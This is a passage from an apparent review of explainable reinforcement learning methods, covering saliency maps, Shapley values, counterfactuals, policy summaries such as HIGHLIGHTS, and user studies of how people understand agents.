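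R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i w_ik)⁺ ] R_k,

where the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2. The first input receives 4.5, the second 1.5 and the third nothing. The total remains 6, and because this holds at every step, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the Q-value.

In Pacman, the z⁺ rule highlighted nearly every object on the screen. Huber and colleagues therefore used an argmax rule, under which each neuron passes all its relevance to the input with the largest contribution. In the example, the first input receives 6 and the others receive nothing. They applied this rule between the convolutional layers, which process the image, and kept the z⁺ rule for the later layers and for the final step to the pixels. The resulting maps concentrate on the area around Pacman, which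 makes them easier to read. But the rule also drops inputs that contribute almost as much as the largest one. If two inputs contribute 3 and 2.9, only the first appears in the map.

A readable map may have little to do with what the agent learned. Huber and colleagues checked this by replacing the network's weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output backwards, and comparing the new maps with the original over 1,000 steps of play. The maps became increasingly different, so they depend on the learned weights. However, they depended too little on the last layers, which turn the processed image into a separate Q-value for each action. The actions share all the earlier layers, so the maps for turning left and turning right may look much the same. Such a map can show what the agent responds to in general, but not why it turned left instead of right.

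The same check exposed a similar fault in the blurring method. In the benchmark by Huber, Limmer and André, its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, because its score combines the changes for all actions. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this. Relevance propagation is still used, and its results still depend on the choice of rule. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses different rules for different inputs, including one that subtracts negative contributions, which the z⁺ rule ignores.

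### Testing what people read into the maps

Even a faithful map only marks regions of a picture, and people have to interpret them. In the table-tennis game Pong, Greydanus and colleagues saw that their agent's map marked little except the agent's own paddle while the ball approached. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that beats this particular opponent. This is plausible, but the map alone doesn't establish it.

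In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims used a map to explain what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They used versions of Atari games in which they could change the game itself, for example by moving the bricks, rather than only distort the pixels. This produces a normal screen, whereas a blurred patch may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

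The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel then lights up in the saliency map. This suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, in which case the bright area should move with the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. The bright area became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when the wall moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The agent had evidently not learned a concept of a tunnel that applied wherever the tunnel was.

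The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way in each case. In the last test, they tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they get closer. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak at best, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

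These tests covered one agent in each of two games, so they don't show how often such readings fail. The failures came from interpreting a bright region as a concept such as "tunnel" or "nearby enemy", and don't show that the maps were wrong about pixels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means. The tests don't address whether the maps help people understand an agent.

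### Dividing the estimate among the features

The effect of hiding one feature can depend on which others are visible. If two features carry the same information, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by measuring a feature's effect in every possible combination with the others. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies them to an agent's actions, the rewards it obtains and its value estimates.

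Let F be the set of all n features and v(C) the estimate when only the features in the set C are known. The share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum covers every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is the change in the estimate when feature i becomes known. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that the result is the average change over all orders in which the features could become known. The shares add up to the difference between the estimate with all features known and the estimate with none.

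Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car that passes two junctions on its way to a goal. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each move earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the values are 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. If neither the arrow nor the distance is known, the best estimate is the average, 8.5. At the first junction, knowing either one identifies the junction and lowers the estimate to 8. Whichever becomes known first accounts for the whole change of −0.5, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a share of −0.25.

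The distance gets this share even if the car steers by the arrow alone, because the calculation handles unknown features by averaging over the states the agent actually visits that match the known ones. In those states, the arrow can be inferred from the distance. Filling in unknown features independently would instead give a share of zero to any feature the network ignores. But this also creates combinations that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and the network's output for an impossible state is hard to interpret. Two people using these different methods can therefore calculate correct Shapley values for the same estimate and reach different conclusions about the distance.

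Each added feature doubles the number of combinations. A version of Minesweeper with 16 squares has 65,536 combinations for each state, and Beechey and colleagues describe this game as close to the limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a faster method that approximates the Shapley values and can adapt as the agent's behaviour changes.

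### Editing the state to see what a value function has learned

Saliency maps and Shapley values show how much a feature matters to an estimate. Counterfactuals also let researchers check whether the estimate changes as the environment's rules require. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) uses counterfactuals to examine whether an agent that learns only from rewards also learns how its environment works.

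The researchers studied Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and mining a diamond, and many of them require earlier ones. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in a game, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses. It sees only its surroundings, its inventory and its levels of health, food, water and energy. The agent receives this information as symbols, so the researchers could change a single item exactly, without the side effects of altering pixels.

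Naderi and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, a common actor-critic method, and froze a version trained for 10 billion steps. They collected 10,000 new games and looked at the critic's estimates. In the game they plot, the estimate was high at the start, fell quickly as the agent collected achievements, and then stayed near zero except for a brief rise when the agent found a diamond. This makes sense because the game has a limited amount of reward, and less remains after each achievement. But the agent has no memory, so the critic can't count past achievements.

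The researchers suspected that the critic was using the inventory as a measure of progress. They first took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one after another, changing nothing else. The estimate generally fell. For a larger test, they took one state from 20 per cent of the way through each game and one from 80 per cent, and swapped the two inventories. If the critic's estimate falls because a fuller inventory signals less reward to come, the inventory from the later state should lower the estimate in both scenes. It did in 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs.

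If the inventory had no effect and the two comparisons were independent coin tosses, only about a quarter of the pairs would have passed. The critic clearly uses the inventory. Naderi and colleagues also call the inventory the dominant signal, but the test doesn't establish this because they never compared its effect with that of the rest of the scene.

They tested other rules of the game in the same way. For each rule, they wrote down which version of a state should have the highest estimate, created the versions, and counted how often the critic rated the expected one highest.

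| What the researchers changed | Expected result | States | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest estimate with both | 3,483 | 96% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest estimate with both | 6,567 | 88% |
| Ripe plant or unripe plant | Higher estimate for the ripe plant, which the agent can eat | 1,883 | 99% |
| Visible water, at high and low levels of health and water | Water adds most when both levels are low | 9,473 | 82% |
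| Visible cows, at high and low levels of health and food | Cows add most when both levels are low | 9,692 | 83% |

The agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, and Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned this rule. The 96 per cent result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. If the critic always added 1 to its estimate for a diamond and 0.5 for a pickaxe, the version with both would still get the highest estimate, even though the critic hadn't learned that mining one requires the other. The inventory result makes this less likely, since extra items usually lower the estimate. A more direct test would check whether a diamond adds more to the estimate when the agent has the pickaxe.

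The water and food tests make this kind of comparison and provide better evidence. With health set to 2, in 98 per cent of states visible water added more to the estimate when the water level was empty than when it was full. For food, the figure was almost 100 per cent. The lower figures in the table are mainly due to the tests also requiring water or food to matter more to an agent in poor health.

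All the states in the table come from moments just before the agent succeeded, so the tests cover only familiar situations. The method also worked poorly for common materials. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the critic typically gave a lower estimate to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone alone. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory effect. They may be right, but they are then counting results that match the rules as evidence of knowledge while explaining results that conflict with the rules in another way. They describe their overall finding as an implicit world model, but the tests show that the estimate responds correctly to several rules, not that the network can predict what will happen next.

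The estimates also help explain why the agent died by walking into lava in 69 per cent of the games. Lava ends the game without a penalty, while starvation first takes away health points, with a penalty of 0.1 for each. Staying alive brings little reward once the achievements are used up. Even if the agent loses a health point and regains it ten steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Just before the agent entered lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 72 per cent of cases, and food, water or energy was almost always at 2 or below.

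This fits the idea that the agent learned to end the game when it expected a loss. But estimates are close to zero late in most games, and Naderi and colleagues don't report how often the estimates were negative when the agent stayed away from lava. Stronger evidence comes from a second agent, which received an extra penalty of 2 for dying. It no longer ended games this way, and it succeeded more often at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. The researchers trained each agent only once, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

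### Finding a change that alters the action

Naderi and colleagues decided in advance which features to change. Search methods instead look for changes that lead the agent to act differently. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Their method describes a state by a few features and measures the distance between two states as

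d(s, s′) = Σ |x_j − x′_j| + (number of categories that differ),

where the sum covers numerical features, such as coordinates, and the categories are features such as a passenger's location. Starting from the state to be explained, the program asks the policy for its action in every state one step away. Where the action is the same, it continues to that state's neighbours, and where the action differs, it stops. The connected set of states with the same action is the robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals.

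Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on a taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger on a small grid. When the taxi had to drive south to reach its passenger, a half-trained agent wrongly drove north, and any single change to the state altered its action. The fully trained agent drove south, and its region contained 125 states. When the taxi was already at the passenger's location, the trained agent's region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. This small region is also correct, because the taxi should pick up the passenger only at that location, whatever the destination. The size of a region is therefore not by itself a measure of quality.

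STACHE also examines an agent that crosses an empty six-by-six grid to reach a goal. In one state, the agent chose to move forward, and that decision held across a region of 16 states. In another, the region contained only two states, and moving the agent up by one cell made it turn instead. The agent's average reward would not reveal such a fragile decision. However, a fragile decision matters only if the agent reaches that state, and STACHE includes states the agent may never reach. The results also depend on which features the user chooses to describe the state, and a full search takes too long when the region is very large.

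Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, put more weight on whether the agent could reach the changed state. Their software library, EARL, contains four methods. One trains a generative network to turn a state into a similar one in which the agent would act differently. The other three, variants of RACCER, search through sequences of actions. Two of them start from the current state and look for a future state with a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for a different sequence of actions from there. All three prefer states that are few actions away, likely under the agent's policy and not dependent on luck.

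Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 features, in which the agent moves bikes between stations to prevent shortages. They chose 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value, and each method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of them. The generative network took more than half a day to train but then produced each explanation in less than a millisecond. Only 82 per cent of its states were plausible. A state is implausible if, for example, a station has more bikes than it can hold. The RACCER variants needed no training and produced only plausible states, but they took between 35 and 191 seconds for each.

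In the best case, the counterfactual differed from the original state in 31 per cent of its features, or about 12 of 38. The generative network's counterfactuals differed in 69 per cent. When a dozen features change together, a person can't tell which of them altered the decision. STACHE's smallest changes isolate the cause but may produce a state that never arises. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether users found their explanations helpful.

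### From an estimate to a decision

An exact change to the input can establish a cause. If the estimate falls when a ripe plant becomes unripe and everything else stays the same, ripeness raised the estimate in that state. STACHE similarly establishes which action the policy takes in every state it checks. Neither result shows what happens in untested states.

Whether a feature that changes the estimate also changes the action depends on the agent. In a DQN, a feature that changes which action has the highest Q-value changes the decision. A trained PPO agent chooses its actions without the critic, so the diamond test measures the critic's estimate and can only suggest why the agent mines the diamond. Giving the same edited states to the actor would test directly whether the edits change the agent's actions.

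Even a perfect estimate can fail to explain why an agent chose a move. Beechey and colleagues describe noughts and crosses between two flawless players, which always ends in a draw. Every position therefore has a value of zero, and every square has a Shapley value of zero for the estimate. Yet in one position the agent must block a line immediately or lose. When the researchers calculated how each square affects the result through the agent's choice of move, the opponent's two marks in that line had the largest shares.

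Claims about an agent's strategy, such as that it aims at tunnels or uses the score to find its way, concern many decisions in a row, so researchers have to test them by changing the game and letting the agent play on. In Amidar, the saliency map highlighted the score, which suggested that the agent relied on it. Atrey and colleagues confirmed this by changing the score, after which the agent earned less reward.

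## How can an agent's whole policy be summarised?

An agent makes thousands of decisions in a few games, and most of them reveal little about its policy. A self-driving car might spend an hour in a traffic jam, and a person watching the recording would probably stop paying attention before anything difficult happened. A policy summary shows what the agent does in a small selection of states. Summary methods differ in how they select those states and in their assumptions about how people reason from them.

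Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, defined summarising a policy as choosing k trajectories from recordings of the agent. A trajectory is a run of l consecutive states with the actions the agent took in them, which a viewer sees as a short clip. k limits the time and effort required of the viewer. Amir and Amir chose clips over single states because a single state shows very little without what came before and after.

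This definition leaves open which clips are best. A summary could favour states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward, states that differ from one another, or states that the agent meets often. HIGHLIGHTS uses the first criterion, and a variant adds the second. Neither selects states by how often the agent meets them, so viewers can't tell whether a scene is common or rare.

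### How HIGHLIGHTS selects clips

The algorithm measures state importance as the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

A choice between two turnings has low importance if the driver would arrive at the same time either way, while the choice of whether to leave a motorway is highly important if missing the exit causes a long delay. Researchers had already used this measure of importance to decide when a teaching agent should advise a student agent.

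HIGHLIGHTS builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. The agent takes its next action, and the program keeps the last l states and actions in memory.
2. The program calculates the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than k clips, the program adds the state. If the summary is full, the program adds the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, which it then replaces.
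4. After adding a state, the program waits until a set number of further states have passed and then saves the whole clip.
5. It also ignores new candidates for a set interval, so that the clips don't overlap.
6. It repeats these steps until the agent has played a set number of games.

Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 games. Each clip had 29 states before the important one and 10 after it, and the interval was 50 states. The program stores only a few clips at a time, so it needs little memory and can run while an agent is still training.

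The interval can keep a more important state out of the summary. Suppose the program adds a state with an importance of 20 as Pacman approaches a ghost, and 20 steps later the importance reaches 60. The program skips the second state, and the clip ends before reaching it. Huber and colleagues avoided this by recording 10,000 steps first and then going through the states from most to least important.

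The most important states are often alike, so the summary may show nearly the same scene five times. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the third step. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one, for example by the distance between their features, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important.

Suppose the summary contains four ghost chases with importances of 90, 85, 80 and 75, and one scene with a power pill at 30. A new chase at 82 most resembles the one at 80. The basic algorithm would remove the power-pill scene, because it has the lowest importance. The variant replaces the chase at 80 and keeps the power-pill scene. However, the variant is better at keeping variety than at adding it. If the summary already consisted of five chases, a power-pill scene at 30 would be left out, because it would be less important than the chase it most resembled.

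Huber and colleagues enforced variety more directly by skipping any state that was too similar to one already chosen or to the states around it. To set the threshold, they compared 1,000 random states with each other and took the distance below which the closest 3 per cent of pairs fell. They checked a sample by eye and saw no obvious duplicates.

### Best minus worst, or best minus second best

Huber and colleagues also changed the importance formula, because the original didn't work well for their agents. They used the gap between the two highest Q-values:

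I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − second-highest_a Q(s, a).

The Pacman game in the 2018 study had at most four actions in each state, whereas the Atari version has nine, some of which, such as "left" and "up-left", often have the same effect. Two of the three agents that Huber and colleagues trained clearly avoided certain actions. An agent's estimate for an action it rarely tries may be far too low, and the original formula depends on the lowest estimate.

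Two states show how much the choice of formula matters:

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.9, −50 | 60 | 0.1 |
| B | 10, 4, 3 | 7 | 6 |

The −50 in state A is the value of an action the agent has hardly ever tried. The original formula ranks A far above B because of this one unreliable number. The newer formula ranks B first because every other action there is worth at least 6 less than the best one, while the best two actions in A are almost equally good.

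If the −50 were accurate, the original formula would correctly highlight A, where one action leads to disaster. The newer formula can also fail when actions are similar. If "left" and "up-left" are both worth 10 and every other action is worth −50, the gap between the best two is zero, even though any other action would be far worse. Both formulas also use the agent's own estimates, so a dangerous state may receive a low score if those estimates don't reflect the danger.

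### Can people pick the better agent?

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that play Ms. Pacman. They trained the agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents then scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus of 10 cents for each correct choice. The clips didn't show the score.

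The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips from the agent's play. Participants' odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If people were right 60 per cent of the time with random clips, for example, they would be right 78 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

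The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips. The first clips were particularly misleading for the weakest and strongest agents. The strongest seemed to take more risks early on, and some participants concluded that it would soon die.

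A second experiment, with 48 new participants, compared the diversity variant with the basic algorithm and random clips. Both versions of HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips. The variant improved on the basic algorithm only when participants chose between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where it made the odds of a correct choice 4.2 times as high. Huber and colleagues later reported this improvement as being between the medium and strong agents in their text, but between the weak and medium agents in a figure caption. The caption matches the original results.

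The reasons participants gave for their choices show both the strength and the weakness of such summaries. For the closest pair, many mentioned that ghosts caught the weaker agent in one clip or that the other agent ate ghosts. Those clips showed real differences in skill, but one capture in five clips from 50 games doesn't show how often the agent gets caught. Other participants looked at how much of the maze the agent had cleared, which let them partly judge its progress without the score.

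People were also poor judges of how much they had learned. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with basic HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggested after the first experiment that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. To compare two agents, they propose showing states where the agents act differently, rather than summarising each agent separately.

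### Choosing states from which people can infer the rest

Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, some methods start with a model of how people reason from the states they see, and choose the states from which such a person could best reconstruct the policy. Huber and colleagues describe two such models in work by Huang's and Lage's research groups. The imitation learning model assumes that the person maps states to actions, and so expects the agent to repeat in a similar state what it did in the one shown. The inverse reinforcement learning model assumes that the person works out which rewards would make the agent's actions sensible, then predicts what an agent with those rewards would do elsewhere.

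Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, explains how the second model turns a demonstration into information. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of moves and the amount of mud crossed. If the agent acts optimally, the route it takes must be at least as good as any alternative:

w · (μ* − μ′) ≥ 0,

where w lists the weights, and μ* and μ′ list the discounted feature totals for the chosen route and the alternative. Each demonstration therefore rules out every set of weights under which another route would have been better.

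Suppose a taxi loses 1 point for every move and an unknown extra m points for crossing a muddy square, and we ignore discounting. If one clip shows the taxi making two extra moves to avoid one muddy square, m must be at least 2. If another shows it crossing the mud when the detour would take four extra moves, m can be at most 4. Together, the clips place m between 2 and 4. No number of clips on dry ground would narrow down m. A person who only imitates the taxi would learn what to do on these two maps and similar ones.

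The calculation assumes that the agent acts optimally, which trained agents often don't. If the taxi crosses the mud by mistake, a person using this reasoning will conclude that it has no reason to avoid mud. The person also has to notice the relevant features. According to Huber and colleagues, studies by both groups found that people predicted actions better when the summary matched the way they reasoned, but that people may reason differently in different situations. It is therefore not safe to assume a single model of the reader. This matters in areas such as driving and prescribing drugs, where Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), want human evaluators to help guard against failures in an agent's training.

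### Teaching a policy as a lesson

A summary can also take the form of a lesson, in which people watch demonstrations, predict what the agent will do on a new map, and receive feedback. Narayan reports that Lee's group improved people's predictions in earlier studies by ordering demonstrations from easy to hard and by adding feedback. A program can keep track of many beliefs the person might hold about the reward weights. After each demonstration it gives more weight to the beliefs that fit, and after each test it corrects them using the person's answer. It can then choose a demonstration that targets a likely misunderstanding.

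Narayan tested whether mistakes make such lessons more effective, as they do in some mathematics classes. Participants learned the policies of two robots on small grids. One was a taxi that delivers packages, and the other could ride a skateboard to make its moves cheaper. The display replaced mud and other objects with coloured shapes, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and maps, but the practice tests came in three forms:

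- The control group predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group predicted the route and explained their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained the error and then corrected it.

The wrong routes were mainly the most common mistakes from an earlier study that used the same lessons. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned about a day later for a second test. The results didn't support any of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly in their predictions on either test, in how their results changed between the tests, or in their ratings of understanding and effort. On average, both experimental groups gave more correct answers on the second test than on the first, while the control group gave fewer. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but with only 8 to 12 people in each group, differences of this size could easily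 be due to chance.

The written explanations are more informative. Narayan classified them by type of reasoning. Of the 25 people in the two groups that wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes, and only two mainly imitated earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards generally made better predictions. These results support the assumption behind the lessons, but the lessons focused on trade-offs between costs, which probably encouraged people to reason that way.

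### Intermediate goals and graphs

Another approach is to describe a policy by its intermediate goals, on the assumption that people understand behaviour best that way. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) call these goals strategic states. For example, an agent going to the far corner of a grid of four connected rooms has to pass through doors. Their method found the rooms and doors with no information about the layout beyond the policy's moves.

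It first finds the likeliest path between every pair of states under the policy. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step has a length of −log p, where p is its probability, the shortest path is also the likeliest. The method then groups states that such paths connect well. Within each group, it counts how many of the likeliest paths to other groups pass through each state:

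C(s, Φ) = number of likeliest paths from other states in group Φ to states outside Φ that pass through s.

A door has a high count because most paths out of the room go through it. The method selects the states with the highest counts but penalises choosing states close to each other, so that it doesn't pick several squares beside the same door. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, it doesn't need Q-values.

Most games have too many possible states for this calculation, so Luss and colleagues included only states within a fixed number of moves from a starting point. This makes each explanation local, but several together can suggest the agent's general aim. In a user study with 32 usable responses, participants judged whether a Pacman agent was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost. They were right significantly more often with strategic states than with a decision tree, even though the researchers had added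 pictures to make the tree easier to read. Participants found fewer than 5 per cent of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25 per cent of the trees. The study didn't include HIGHLIGHTS, so it doesn't show whether goals work better than clips.

An abstract policy graph presents the policy as a kind of flow chart. Each node stands for a group of states that share certain features, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The reader has to be able to follow the chart, and someone has to choose features the reader understands. Even then, the graph can become too large to read. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a graph for three rescue robots that had 63 nodes and 577 transitions, even though it used only six yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot had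 detected the victim.

### Charts for teams of agents

Boggess and colleagues therefore used the graph to find the most probable path from start to finish, and kept only the steps where robots completed a task. The result is a small chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. In one example, a ground robot and a drone first rescue the victim together, then two ground robots remove an obstacle, and finally the drone puts out a fire.

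They tested the charts on 116 people, who answered questions such as which robots had to cooperate to remove an obstacle. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same path. The answers can be read directly from the chart, whereas viewers of the animation have to notice and remember them. The result therefore shows that a chart is a better way to look up who does what, but not that people could predict what the team would do in a new situation.

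The most probable path may also be a poor guide to what usually happens. With four rescue robots, the path had a length of 23. If each of 23 steps had a probability of 0.9, the path would occur only about 9 per cent of the time, although other paths might lead to the same chart.

The 2022 method treats the team as if one policy controlled every robot. In many real teams, each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, so the order of tasks can vary. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises such teams' policies with Hasse diagrams, which show only the order that is certain. If one robot does task A and another does task B before both do task C together, the diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C but none between A and B. The algorithm combines the robots' task lists, merges shared tasks, and removes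 arrows already implied by others.

For nine rescue robots with seven tasks, a diagram had eight nodes, compared with 534 for a set of separate policy graphs. But each diagram describes one run, whereas the graphs covered 100 runs, and all 100 runs produced different diagrams. The diagram is therefore smaller partly because it leaves out this variation. To show some of it, the researchers gave users the three most frequent plans and their probabilities, as a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with this version and 3.1 with the separate graphs, in about the same time. They rated this version significantly higher only for completeness. Completeness was also the only rating on which the chart did significantly better than the animation in the 2022 study.

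### Summaries in words

A written summary can answer a question about many states at once, such as when a robot performs a certain task. Hayes and Shah's 2017 method describes each state with yes-or-no features and separates the states where the agent takes the action in question from those where it doesn't. It then finds the shortest logical formula that distinguishes the two groups and turns it into a sentence. Boggess, Kraus and Feng adapted this method for teams of agents in both of their studies.

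In 2022, they found that a direct adaptation produced irrelevant conditions. According to its explanation, the drone rescued the victim when it detected the victim and a certain ground robot didn't detect the fire. The explanation left out that a ground robot must help. They added a filter that considers only the robots, features and actions relevant to the task. Participants then answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 2.3 without the filter. However, the filter relies on knowledge of which robots have to cooperate, so some of what participants learned about cooperation came from this knowledge rather than from an analysis of the policy.

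For robots with separate policies, explanations in the 2026 version also include what is uncertain. For example, an explanation might be that task A must come before task C, and that task B may also need to come before C. With these explanations, 21 participants made significantly more correct predictions for all three types of question: when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next.

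Language models let people ask such questions freely, but a fluent answer can be wrong about the policy. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* by using the language model only to turn the question into a database query. The query retrieves matching moments from about 10,000 recorded steps. A separate program converts the numbers into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar moments, and discards the rarer ones. A template then turns what each group has in common into text. When the researchers asked three language models to write the summary instead, the models left out some of the data and presented the rest with flaws.

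One of the agents adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas. To explain when the agent tilts an antenna up, the system lists combinations of conditions, such as low throughput and below-medium interference, with a percentage for each. Terra and colleagues checked these lists by turning them into rules and comparing the rules' actions with the agent's. The actions matched about 80 per cent of the time when each feature had six levels, and about 70 per cent when each had only two.

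The researchers also let the rules control the antennas. The original agent earned an average reward of 0.554 per step, the six-level rules 0.505 and the two-level rules 0.544. The two-level rules earned more than the six-level rules even though they imitated the agent less closely, which shows that good performance is not evidence of a faithful explanation. In two of the other test environments, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the rules did badly because a few wrong actions at critical moments were enough to ruin a run. Terra and colleagues didn't test the texts on people, and a list of about 20 combinations may be hard to use even if accurate.

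### Explaining one recurring behaviour

Some problems appear only across many decisions. Explaining a single action can be too narrow to reveal them, while a summary of the whole policy includes much that is irrelevant. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music recommender that plays the same song for 10 per cent of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so the pattern needs explaining rather than any single decision.

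They propose making such a behaviour the thing to be explained. It should consist of actions, recur across many runs, vary in strength, and concern only certain situations or certain kinds of action. They define a behaviour measure as any function that gives each policy a number:

m: Π → ℝ,

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they suggest collecting situations in which another car is close ahead and averaging the probability that the agent does not slow down. If it slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such situations, the measure is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4.

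The set of situations is fixed, so researchers can calculate the measure without running the agent again. If the policy gives smoothly varying probabilities, they can also calculate how a small change in each network weight would affect the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could use this measure in place of the agent's reward or the probability of a single action. One would identify the training experiences that strengthened the behaviour. Another would use Shapley values to divide the behaviour among the features the agent observes. The third would search for the smallest change to the policy that reduces the behaviour to a chosen level. Rachum and colleagues didn't implement any of the three or test explanations on users.

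The researchers showed how to measure a behaviour during training. On a simulated four-lane motorway, a driving agent first learned to slow down and keep to the right. After about four million steps, it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. To measure this behaviour, the researchers picked six situations in which the agent had steered or accelerated into a crash, and calculated the average probability that it would repeat those actions.

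A measure can easily capture something other than the intended behaviour. The suggested measure of tailgating gives the highest possible score to an agent that always changes lanes to overtake, because the agent doesn't slow down. Rachum and colleagues discuss a related problem with measuring overtaking. If the measure uses situations in which the car ahead is 20 metres away, it may give a low score to an agent that overtakes just as often as others but waits until the gap is 10 metres. An agent may also never encounter some of the chosen situations, in which case its actions there may be arbitrary.

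Someone also has to notice a behaviour before they can define a measure for it. A summary can help, for instance if several clips show a car driving close to the one ahead. ASQ-IT, an earlier tool that Rachum and colleagues describe, can also help. Users specify how a scene should begin and end, such as starting behind another car in one lane and finishing in a different lane, and the tool plays matching clips from recorded runs. The clips show what the agent does in the chosen scenes, while a behaviour measure would show how strong a tendency is and whether it changes with training.

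## How can one test whether a person understands an agent?

Researchers cannot observe a person's mental model of an agent directly, so they set tasks and infer understanding from the answers. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the field has no agreed way to measure understanding. Some tasks are about the agent's next move and others are about its goals or faults, and a person may do well on one kind and badly on another.

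### Predicting the next action

The most direct test is to have the person predict what the agent will do next. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants learned about agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II and then predicted the agents' actions. Researchers can easily find the correct answer by running the policy in the state they show.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists the drawbacks of asking people to predict an agent's next action. People may guess the answer, the task is awkward when there are many possible actions, and a single action reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds. The task also can't be used to test explanations that name the next action.

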